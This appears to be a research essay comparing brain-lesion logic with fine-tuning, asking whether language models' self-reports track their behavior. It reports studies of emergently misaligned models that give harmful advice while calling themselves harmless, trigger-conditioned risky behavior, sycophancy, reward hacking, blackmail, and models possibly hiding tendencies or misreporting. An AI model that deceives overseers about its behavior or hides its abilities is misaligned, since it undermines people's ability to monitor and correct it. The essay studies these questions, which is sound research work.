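Training might instead remove the information from the self-reports. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need topics on which the model gives harmful advice and topics on which it does not. Suppose the model originally admits to giving harmful advice on 69% of the first group and 31% of the second, which is a $d'$ of 1. If training raises the threshold from 0.5 to 3, the rates fall to 2.3% and 0.1%, but $d'$ is still 1. If training removes the information from the self-reports, the two rates will be equal.

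Such small differences are hard to measure in people. With a language model, researchers can often measure the probability of "yes" directly, even if the model would almost always answer "no", and check whether it is higher for the harmful topics. They should also check whether training raised the threshold by different amounts for different topics. If it rose most for the harmful ones, $d'$ would fall even though the signal was intact, much as a drifting threshold may have lowered GY's apparent sensitivity.

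A forced choice also helps, but only if both options are equally incriminating. Weckauff and colleagues asked their model whether it resembled a harmless or a harmful AI system. A model that avoids incriminating answers will choose the harmless one regardless of what it represents about itself. A better question would be whether the model is more likely to give harmful advice about network security or about cooking. Both answers are incriminating, so a tendency to avoid such answers would be less likely to hide information the model still had about itself.

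Researchers could also lower the threshold for admitting, for example by telling the model that a false denial is worse than a false confession. Admissions should then return mainly for the harmful topics if the signal is intact, but rise equally for all topics if it is missing.

If the signal is intact, the self-reports still contain information about the model's behavior. That information might come from the representation that drives the behavior or from a separate one that is correlated with it. Berry and colleagues could hardly distinguish these possibilities in their patients, because statistical models of the two fitted the answers about equally well. In a language model, steering or ablation could help tell them apart.

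## What fine-tuning changes in a model, compared with a brain lesion

Neuropsychologists who study brain-injured patients to learn about healthy minds rely on assumptions about what an injury can do. Researchers who apply this reasoning to language models use fine-tuning in place of the injury. Their conclusions are justified only if fine-tuning satisfies the same assumptions, or if something else can replace them.

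### What an injury can and cannot do

Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, trace the assumptions to Alfonso Caramazza, who set them out in the 1980s, and Max Coltheart, who restated them in 2001. Caramazza and Coltheart assume that the mind consists of modules and that an injury can damage one without damaging the rest. They also assume universality, meaning that all healthy people have roughly the same arrangement of modules. Finally, they assume subtractivity, meaning that an injury can damage or delete parts of this arrangement but, in Coltheart's words, "cannot introduce new ones".

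Neuropsychologists rarely test these assumptions directly. They accept them mainly because conclusions from patients have often agreed with other evidence. Critics of subtractivity point out that the brain reorganizes itself after a stroke. Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that the tissue can reorganize without any new function appearing in the mind. If a stroke destroys a region on the left that is important for reading, its counterpart on the right may take over the same job, or the patient may fall back on a weaker route that healthy readers have but seldom use. Neither would violate subtractivity, because the patient would not have gained a way of reading that no healthy person has.

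Even reorganization that adds no new function can mislead researchers. Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut described patients with damage to the left side of the brain who read very badly and had slight trouble with faces, and patients with damage to the right side who showed the reverse. They concluded that both sides normally process both words and faces. Fischer-Baum and Campana suggest instead that each side normally does one job, and that after an injury the surviving side takes on the lost job and becomes somewhat worse at its own. The scores fit both explanations, which differ on what happened after the injury.

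### Copies of one base model

People differ in many ways before they are injured, so universality is a strong assumption. Fine-tuned copies of the same base model satisfy it exactly, because they start with identical weights. If one copy's behavior later changes and another's self-reports change, no earlier difference between the copies can be the reason.

This advantage disappears when researchers compare different models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to make models better at mathematics. A vector added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training, but the same method closed only a modest part of the corresponding gap in Llama 3.1 8B. Even closely related models can respond differently, as moving vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B to the general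 instruction-following version lowered the second model's accuracy. A double dissociation with one half from Gemma and the other from Qwen would therefore be much weaker evidence than one from two copies of Gemma.

Two copies of a model trained on the same data may change in different ways, much as two patients with the same diagnosis may have different injuries. Caramazza objected to averaging such patients' scores because their injuries might differ in ways that matter. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for the same task five times, varying only the random seed, and the vectors pointed in clearly different directions.

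### What a low-rank adapter adds

Subtractivity is harder to satisfy, because fine-tuning adds something to the model. The most convenient place to see this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Ordinarily, a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. With an adapter, in the notation of Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, its output is

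$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a vector, which is scaled by $\alpha$ and added to the layer's usual output. The rank $r$ is usually small. If $W$ is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter contains only 8,000. $B$ usually starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing (*BaLoRA*, 2026). After training, developers can merge $BA$ into $W$, which leaves no separate adapter in the model.

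Adding weights is not the same as adding a module, however, and an adapter can even subtract. Let $u$ be an activation direction of length 1. If $\alpha/r = 1$, $B = -u$ and $A = u^\top W$, the output becomes

$$h = Wx - u(u^\top Wx)$$

which is the layer's normal output with everything along $u$ removed. This rank-1 adapter is an ablation, about as close to a lesion as a language model can get.

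At the other extreme, training could build a new ability. Most fine-tuning probably does something in between. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning mainly adjusts abilities a model already has. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) works from the assumption that an added vector can only amplify existing features. On this view, fine-tuning is less like a lesion than like an electrode that stimulates part of the brain. The electrode creates no new module, but it can make an existing one do more, which an injury that only impairs or deletes modules cannot.

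### Why an unchanged self-report is not a spared ability

When an injury spares an ability, the patient can still do the task correctly. KF learned word lists as well as healthy people did, which suggested that learning them did not need whatever he had lost. By contrast, the Qwen model trained on bad security advice kept calling itself harmless after training had made that description false. If the ability in question is describing itself accurately, the model either lost that ability or never had it.

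The answer may also have stayed the same for a reason that has no counterpart in brain injury. Fine-tuning on bad security advice doesn't directly penalize the model for calling itself harmless, so its self-description will change only if the training generalizes that far. Similarly, someone who has started interrupting people more often may still call themselves a good listener because nothing has made them reconsider.

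A rank-1 adapter shows how this could happen even if self-reports and behavior share a representation. With $r = 1$, $A$ is a single row of numbers $a$, and the adapter adds

$$\alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,B$$

The adapter always adds along the direction $B$, but the amount depends on the input. Suppose that $B$ is a direction for harmfulness that affects both advice and self-descriptions, that $\alpha = 1$, and that $a = (1, 0)$. For a request for security advice, $x = (1, 0.2)$, so the adapter adds one unit of harmfulness and the model gives harmful advice. For a question about the model's character, $x = (0, 1)$, so the adapter adds nothing and the model describes itself as harmless.

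Researchers can check for this by adding the missing unit of harmfulness when they ask the model to describe itself. If the model then describes itself as harmful, its original self-report shows only that the training did not generalize to that question. If the addition changes the model's advice but not its self-description, that is better evidence that the two outputs depend on different things.

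The model may also contain information about its new behavior that does not appear in its self-reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model to have known habits, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, shared by all the copies, to make each copy describe its own habit, and tested it on copies not used in that training. Without the shared adapter, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of every size named their habits less than 10% of the time. With it, the smallest model named them 37.7% of the time and the largest 77.3%.

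The shared adapter probably did not teach the models a new skill, because when Shenoy and colleagues replaced it with a single vector added at one layer, the rate still rose to 2.38 times the baseline. The vector is the same for every copy, so it cannot contain a description of each copy's habit, and that information must come from the copy itself.

The method also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to models without the habits in its training data, it tended to make them report those habits. They also tested models trained by other researchers. Hiding abilities, or something similar, came up in 33.0% of answers from two models trained to do so, and in 15.8% of answers from models trained to hide different habits. Reports produced this way should therefore be compared with reports from models that lack the habit.

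In those experiments, someone had chosen each habit in advance. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects instead. They collected 213 fine-tuned models published by others, measured whether each had become more or less likely than its base model to comply with harmful requests, and trained adapters to report the change. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and kinds of harm that were not in their training data.

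Yoshida and colleagues then traced the verdict "safer" or "riskier" mainly to the output of the original weights in the MLPs of late layers, rather than to the weights that fine-tuning had added. The added weights may still have contributed, because those in earlier layers change the activations that the late layers receive, and the original weights can produce a different verdict when their input changes.

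### An adapter that acts like one vector

Sometimes self-reports do change along with behavior, without any special adapter. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by training models on choices between a safe option and a risky one, such as a post that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The training answers did not label either option as risky. Afterwards, models that had learned to take the gamble also described themselves as risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues both started from these experiments.

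Wang and colleagues repeated this with Gemma 3 12B and found that an adapter in a single layer, near the middle of the model, worked as well as adapters in every layer. They recorded the vector that this adapter added at each of 20 tokens from a description of the Battle of Trafalgar and 20 tokens from a training example. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Nearly all of the 780 values were close to 1 or −1. The adapter therefore used essentially one direction, although its rank of 64 allowed it to use 64 independent directions.

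Cosine similarity does not measure length, so this result alone does not show whether the adapter added the same amount everywhere. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a fixed vector with no adapter. It changed the model's self-descriptions at least as well as the adapter had, so adding a constant vector is enough for this task.

An adapter that adds its vector even to a passage about a naval battle will probably also add it when someone asks the model about its attitude toward risk, which would explain why training on choices also affects self-reports. In the earlier example with $a = (1, 0)$, the model still described itself as harmless because the adapter had no effect on that question.

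A vector like this may be a product of unusually narrow training. Minder and colleagues examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment, and found constant shifts in their activations even on unrelated web text. When they amplified the shift in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns. They suspect overfitting, since a model can do well on training examples that share a theme by favoring that theme all the time. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift. Self-reports may therefore follow behavior more closely after narrow training than after the varied training that commercial models receive.

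A constant vector also doesn't affect everything a model does in the same way. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, Gemma had to choose risky options when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. Adding a fixed vector, whether or not the trigger was there, produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples, although the models failed to report that they had a trigger. The vector seems to change what later attention layers pick up from the prompt. The trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's attention queries, the numbers that help determine which parts of the text a token draws information from. A constant vector can therefore change a model's behavior in only some contexts, and could in the same way change behavior without changing self-reports.

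### How little it takes to change a self-description

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small an adapter could be and still change what a model says about itself. They trained models to make risky choices, write insecure code, and play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a target word without saying it first. The target words were "ring" and "spring". They compared a rank-1 adapter in one layer with a much larger adapter in every layer. They also extracted a steering vector from the small adapter's effects and trained another vector directly. The table gives the proportion of answers that counted as self-aware.

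| What they added | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The smallest adapter matched the large one on the risk and code tasks and fell somewhat short on the word game. The comparison slightly favors the small adapter because Bozoukov and colleagues reported only its best layer for each task. One vector can predictably replace this adapter, since a rank-1 adapter in one layer can only add multiples of $B$. It is more informative that a fixed amount of the vector does nearly as well as an amount that varies with the input.

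All of these scores come from questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" They do not measure whether a model with the vector actually writes insecure code or wins the word game, so a vector that changed only self-descriptions would get the same scores. Bozoukov and colleagues describe the vector as recovering nearly all of the fine-tuned model's behavioral effect, but the experiment shows only how easily training can change a self-report.

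Bozoukov and colleagues also compared the vectors for risk with those for insecure code. The cosine similarities were between −0.27 and 0.19, and they concluded that a model's self-awareness is specific to each domain. These values are low but still larger in magnitude than chance would produce, since two random directions in 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude. A low value is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two vectors for the same trait would be. Wang and colleagues' five vectors for one task pointed in different directions but had the same effect.

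The other test is more convincing because it measures what the vectors do. Adding risk vectors to a model produced self-aware answers about insecure code only 18–22% of the time, and code vectors produced self-aware answers about risk only 10–11% of the time. Removing from the risk vectors whatever they shared with the code vectors hardly reduced their effect on answers about risk.

Even so, this does not show that a model has a separate self-model for each trait. Being reckless with money and writing insecure code are different traits, so we would expect a model to represent them along different directions. A person's belief that they are tall differs from their belief that they are shy, but both can be part of one self-image. If a language model had one self-model with an entry for each trait, changing the entry for risk should not affect the entry for code.

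### Does one vector mean one mechanism?

If a single vector changes both a model's choices and its self-reports, both may seem to depend on one mechanism. Preliminary experiments with the risk-trained Gemma model tested this by looking for a mechanism specific to self-awareness. The researchers added the adapter's learned vector, at various strengths, to each of the model's 48 layers in turn. They used four sets of ten questions: questions about the model's own attitude to risk, the same questions without the word "you", choices like those in the training data, and choices in a new format.

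The vector worked at roughly the same layers for all four sets. It may have worked at slightly later layers for the questions about the model itself, but the same was true of the choices in the new format. Removing "you" made little difference. The researchers suggested there might be no separate awareness mechanism.

One critic replied that the vector had less effect on the questions about the model itself, so those answers might depend on something else as well. The researchers answered that the sets of questions differed too much for comparing effect sizes to be very informative, and that the range of layers was better evidence. They also accepted that the evidence was inconclusive.

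The range of layers is also weak evidence about whether the mechanisms are separate, because a vector added at one layer travels up the residual stream to all later layers. If one mechanism in layer 30 makes the choice and another in layer 35 produces the self-report, a vector added anywhere below layer 30 reaches both. It would affect answers to the two sets of questions differently only if added between layers 30 and 35, and that difference would be easy to miss with ten questions. If both mechanisms were in layer 30, there would be no difference. A large difference between the ranges would have been evidence for separate mechanisms, so finding none is slight evidence against them.

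A better argument for something shared is that self-reports changed at all when the training data contained only choices. In a simplified model, let $h$ be the activations at the layer where training adds a vector $v$. The tendency to choose the risky option is $u \cdot h$, and the tendency to call oneself risk-seeking is $w \cdot h$. Training starts with $v = 0$ and rewards only choices, so it pushes $v$ along $u$ and nowhere else. If it ends at $v = cu$, where $u$ has length 1, the tendency to choose the risky option rises by $c$ and the tendency to call oneself risk-seeking rises by

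$$c\,(w \cdot u)$$

With $u = (1, 0)$, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 5$, the choice output rises by 5 and the self-report output by 3. If $w$ were $(0, 1)$, the self-report output would not rise. A change in self-reports therefore suggests that the two outputs depend partly on the same direction at that layer. Real networks are more complicated, but if the two mechanisms were unrelated, training on choices alone would be unlikely to keep producing vectors that also shift self-reports in the matching direction.

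A shared direction at one layer can still feed separate mechanisms in later layers. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the base model already represents the concept of risk, that circuits for various tasks use this representation, and that training finds a vector that amplifies it. If so, damaging one of those circuits could change the model's self-reports without changing its choices, even though a single vector had changed both.

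The vector might also affect self-reports in a cruder way, by making certain words more likely. Researchers identify the words a vector makes more likely by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token probabilities. For the vector from the safety-trained Gemma, the top words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. A model that has become more likely to write "cautious" in any context will also write it more often when asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, even if no self-model is involved.

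The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for mathematics mostly made Qwen more likely to begin its answer with "To". When they put "To" at the start of the answer without using the vector, accuracy rose by 10–11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

Promoting words like "risky" cannot explain the choices, though, because the model had to answer those with a single letter, A or B, and the risky option was equally likely to be either. So if word promotion explains the self-reports, the same vector affects self-reports directly at the output and choices through later layers. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector added one layer before the last in Qwen worked in both ways, partly by a direct effect on the output and partly through the final layer's MLP.

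Word promotion is unlikely to explain all of the self-reports, either. Bozoukov and colleagues also asked their models to rate their attitude to risk from 0 to 100, and making the word "risky" more likely does not by itself produce a high number. All the answers about risk counted as self-aware, so the ratings presumably moved in the right direction too.

Researchers could settle this by giving the self-report questions lettered options in random order, as the choice questions already do. They could also add the vector at a middle layer and subtract it just before the output, which would cancel its direct effect on the output words but keep its effects through the layers in between. If the self-reports still changed, the vector could not be working only by making certain words more likely.

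## Whether a model's self-reports are about that model

Adding a vector to Gemma's activations can change how the model describes its attitude to risk, but the description could express a belief about AI assistants in general. A self-model can dissociate from a behavior policy only if the model has a self-model. Blandfort and Pawar searched for one on a large scale and found almost no sign of one.

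### Predicting behavior from self-reports

Between June and August 2026, the study tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested each frontier model both with and without reasoning before answering, for a total of twelve entries. Nine evaluations measured how often each model did things such as discriminate by race or age, lie under pressure or resort to blackmail.

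Every evaluation covers a range of conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model drops a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. The researchers asked each model to predict its rates, then correlated the predictions with the measurements. If the measured rates in three subjects are 10%, 30% and 50% and the model predicts 5%, 10% and 15%, the correlation is 1, even though every prediction is too low. A model that gives the same prediction for every subject scores zero.

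| Information provided | Who answered, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
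| Exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. Averaging the other models' measured behavior, without using any self-reports, gave +0.53. The frontier models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models', although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

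### What the controls exclude

Noisy measurements alone could produce a low correlation, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach despite the noise, and dropped cases where the measurements were too unreliable. Even with the exact items, the median self-prediction reached only 27% of that maximum. The models' answers were also consistent when they repeated the questions.

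A model might predict its behavior poorly because it imagined different situations from those in the test. Showing it the exact items rules this out for the five evaluations with short exchanges. In the other four, the model acts over many steps but saw only the starting point, so poor predictions may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction.

If accurate predictions came from information about the particular model, they should have become less accurate when the questions were about AI agents in general. But the descriptions of the situations still used "you", so the model may still have predicted its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person for the six smaller models. With the exact items, the correlation was +0.37 for questions about the model itself and +0.38 for questions about assistants in general.

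Averaging several models' answers removes noise that one model's answers contain, so the +0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence than it looks. A fairer test compares how well a single model's answers fit its own behavior and other models' behavior. The average correlations were +0.27 with its own and +0.25 with the others'. A similar swap checked whether Claude Sonnet 4 was simply better at interpreting records of past behavior. Six models each read all six models' records and did no better with their own (+0.24) than with the others' (+0.25).

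The models might also know their tendencies and hide them. To test this, the researchers gave each model lists of behaviors and asked only how many it would engage in. Comparing the counts for lists with and without a sensitive behavior gives a rate for that behavior without requiring the model to admit to it. In the four evaluations where they tried this, the correlation was 0.00. Asking in slang got one model to give informative answers instead of denials, but the same wording did not work on the others. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

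After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behavior. This may reflect slight self-knowledge or general insight into the items that the other models' average behavior does not capture.

### How much there was to know

If all models behaved alike, self-knowledge and general knowledge would produce the same predictions. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as

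$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and $c$ is the highest correlation that the noise allows. With $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, the share is about 0.56.

The share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions and about 0.10 for reward hacking, which here means choosing an answer that earns more points even though the model believes it is wrong. Failing to find self-knowledge in these two evaluations is weak evidence that models lack it. The share was about 0.97 when models worked as airline agents and customers pressed them to break the rules.

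The airline evaluation is a weak test for other reasons, since it had only seven conditions and showed the models only the starting point. Questions about the model itself scored +0.11, against −0.09 for questions about AI agents in general, but other models' answers about themselves scored +0.24. The discrimination evaluation is more informative because its model-specific share was 0.76, it had 33 conditions, and it showed the models each decision in full. Questions about the model itself and questions about AI agents in general both scored +0.26. This is better evidence against a self-model than the average over all nine evaluations, although the small unexplained correlation also appeared here, at +0.15.

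### Flattery and training on a model's own record

Asking about "you" did change the predicted rates. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they were given the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, models predicted higher rates for themselves. A model asked about itself often states a rule, such as "I would not", and predicts exactly zero, but it is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about assistants in general.

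Removing "you" does not always make the predicted level more accurate. For reward hacking, the models' predictions about themselves were too low by 0.02 on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were too high by 0.31.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to create self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on records of their own yes-or-no answers. The models became better at predicting such answers, but the training also changed the answers. One measure of the tendency to say yes regardless of the question changed by 0.27 on average in Llama 3.3 70B and by 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. Some of what Llama learned about its answers was therefore out of date by the end of training. The models also did not consistently become better at predicting their other behaviors.

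### Models that predict themselves better than others can

Other experiments found that models do have privileged access to facts about themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict features of their own answers without writing the answers first. For example, the researchers might ask a model for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u".

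Llama 70B, trained on facts about its own behavior, predicted that behavior correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, a difference in general ability cannot explain both results.

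Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. Its self-predictions had partly changed to match its behavior, unlike the self-description of the Qwen model trained on bad security advice.

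Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by computing the answer they would give and then extracting the requested feature. This would not require a self-model, because the behavior policy would supply the information. The ability was also limited. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and even after training they could not predict, for instance, the name of the main character in a story they would write.

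Close relatives of a model can also have an advantage in explaining it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what activates particular directions inside Llama 3.1 8B. Out of 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2, the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, which does not require a model to represent itself.

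Some experiments found no privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different, and each model judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after the same training. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, but another model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

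### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report what drives their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. In one task, the model imagined being Macbeth and chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. A random set of weights determined each character's choices, and the training data included the choices but not the weights.

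The researchers used thousands of new choices to estimate the weights that the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

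Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning may have stored facts about the preferences, which the models later retrieved without monitoring how they made a decision. A stored fact about a model's own preferences would count as a small self-model. But these preferences belonged to characters, so the models may have learned about Macbeth much as a reader learns about a character from his actions.

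### Detecting an injected concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a more direct test in 2025. Researchers steer the model with the direction for a concept such as "bread". They tell the model that they do this on half of the trials and ask whether it detects an "injected thought" and, if so, what it is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials with an injection, and almost never reported an injected thought on trials without one.

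*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces this ability in Gemma 3 27B, which detected about 39% of injections in a middle layer with no false alarms. The researchers divided the MLPs' activity into features, patterns that each respond to a certain kind of input. Some features in later layers, called gates, make the model more likely to answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Other features, called evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each responds most to injections in a particular direction.

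A simplified version with two carriers shows why the circuit needs both kinds of feature. Let $s$ be the distance that an injection moves the activations along some direction, positive one way and negative the other:

$$c_1 = \max(0, s), \qquad c_2 = \max(0, -s), \qquad g = \max(0,\; 6 - 2c_1 - 2c_2)$$

Suppose the model answers "No" whenever the gate $g$ is above 3. Without an injection, $s = 0$ and $g = 6$, so it answers "No". If $s$ is 3 or −3, one carrier rises to 3 and the gate falls to 0, so the model can report an injection. Either carrier alone would miss injections in the opposite direction.

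Interventions on the gates support this account. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal levels, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to levels typical of an injection but injected nothing, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

Naming the concept uses partly different mechanisms from detecting it. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model finish it. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming is also less impressive than detection, because adding a direction for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has detected anything.

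Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found the opposite pattern in Qwen3 235B. Stopping the injection just before the model replied hardly changed detection, but the model mentioned the correct concept much less often after middle- or late-layer injections. Together with the Gemma result, this resembles a double dissociation between detecting and naming, though the two results come from different models. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time, so it apparently detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was.

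Part of the effect is a bias toward saying yes. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At layer 30, where it detected 53.9% of injections, injections of one strength also led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. The bias does not explain the whole effect, because at this and some other layers Qwen answered yes more often to the real question than to such control questions.

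### Why these results are compatible

The best evidence for privileged access concerns the computation a model is performing at the time, such as its answer to one prompt or its response to a vector just added to its activations. A rate of sycophancy, by contrast, describes behavior across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar showed that a model can improve at the first kind of self-knowledge with almost no improvement in the second. They trained four models to predict features of single responses, much as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% on new categories, while the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior hardly changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

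They suggest that the activations contain the information needed for a single answer but not for a general tendency. That explains why models do badly when they see only a description of a situation. It explains less well why they do badly with the exact items, since the models then predicted one item at a time and the researchers averaged the predictions. The models may not simulate their own answers unless trained to, and what they learn by predicting features such as the second character of an answer may not carry over to more complicated behavior. Binder and colleagues also found little transfer to other kinds of task.

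Fine-tuning complicates the distinction. Macbeth's weights apply to many choices, yet the models could report them, and models trained on risky choices can describe themselves as risk-seeking. In both cases, narrow training had recently changed the behavior being reported. That training may have stored a fact about the behavior or altered a representation that affects both choices and self-reports. Most of the tendencies that Blandfort and Pawar measured had no such simple origin, so the models may have had no comparable information to report.

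### What a gap shows if self-reports are generic

A gap between a model's self-reports and its behavior can show that the reports are not computed from the behavior policy, provided that a raised threshold for admitting harm is not hiding the connection. It does not show that the model has a separate self-model, because the reports may instead express a general picture of AI assistants. Such reports would not change with the particular model's behavior, just as an almanac's temperature for June 1 stays the same when that day turns out unusually cold.

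Even a double dissociation would not show whether a model's self-reports are about that model. If training on articles about reckless AI assistants changed only the model's self-reports, and training on risky choices changed only its behavior, this would separate the behavior policy from general knowledge about AI. That would be unsurprising, since a person can also learn facts about drivers without starting to drive differently.

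Evidence for a self-model must show that the model's self-reports are about that model in particular. After each round of fine-tuning, researchers could ask the model the same questions about itself, AI assistants in general and another named model. If all the answers change in the same way, training has probably changed the model's picture of AI assistants in general. If only the answers about itself change, and by a similar amount on every topic, the model may be flattering itself more or less than before. A self-model would be more plausible if the answers about itself correctly identified the topics on which it now differed from other models.

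The security-advice model's choice of the harmless description would not be evidence that its self-reports are about itself, because a model that knew only how AI assistants usually behave might well have made the same choice.

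## Fine-tuned models whose self-reports and behavior come apart

Fine-tuning often changes a model's self-reports along with its behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure solutions to coding tasks, which made the models broadly misaligned. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

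After each round, the researchers asked every model 320 provocative questions, ten times each, and scored only the most harmful of the ten answers to each question. They also asked the models which trait described them in each of six pairs, such as harmless or harmful and honest or dishonest. The models answered by choosing a word, giving a number, rating a statement or using a particular language. In the language version, a prompt might state that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German. Both scores in the table run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

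| Model and training data | Score | Original | Misaligned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | Harm | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| | Self-rating | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1, code | Harm | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| | Self-rating | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | Harm | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| | Self-rating | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | Harm | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
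| | Self-rating | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, harm and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79. This does not establish a shared mechanism, just as an association between impairments in patients does not.

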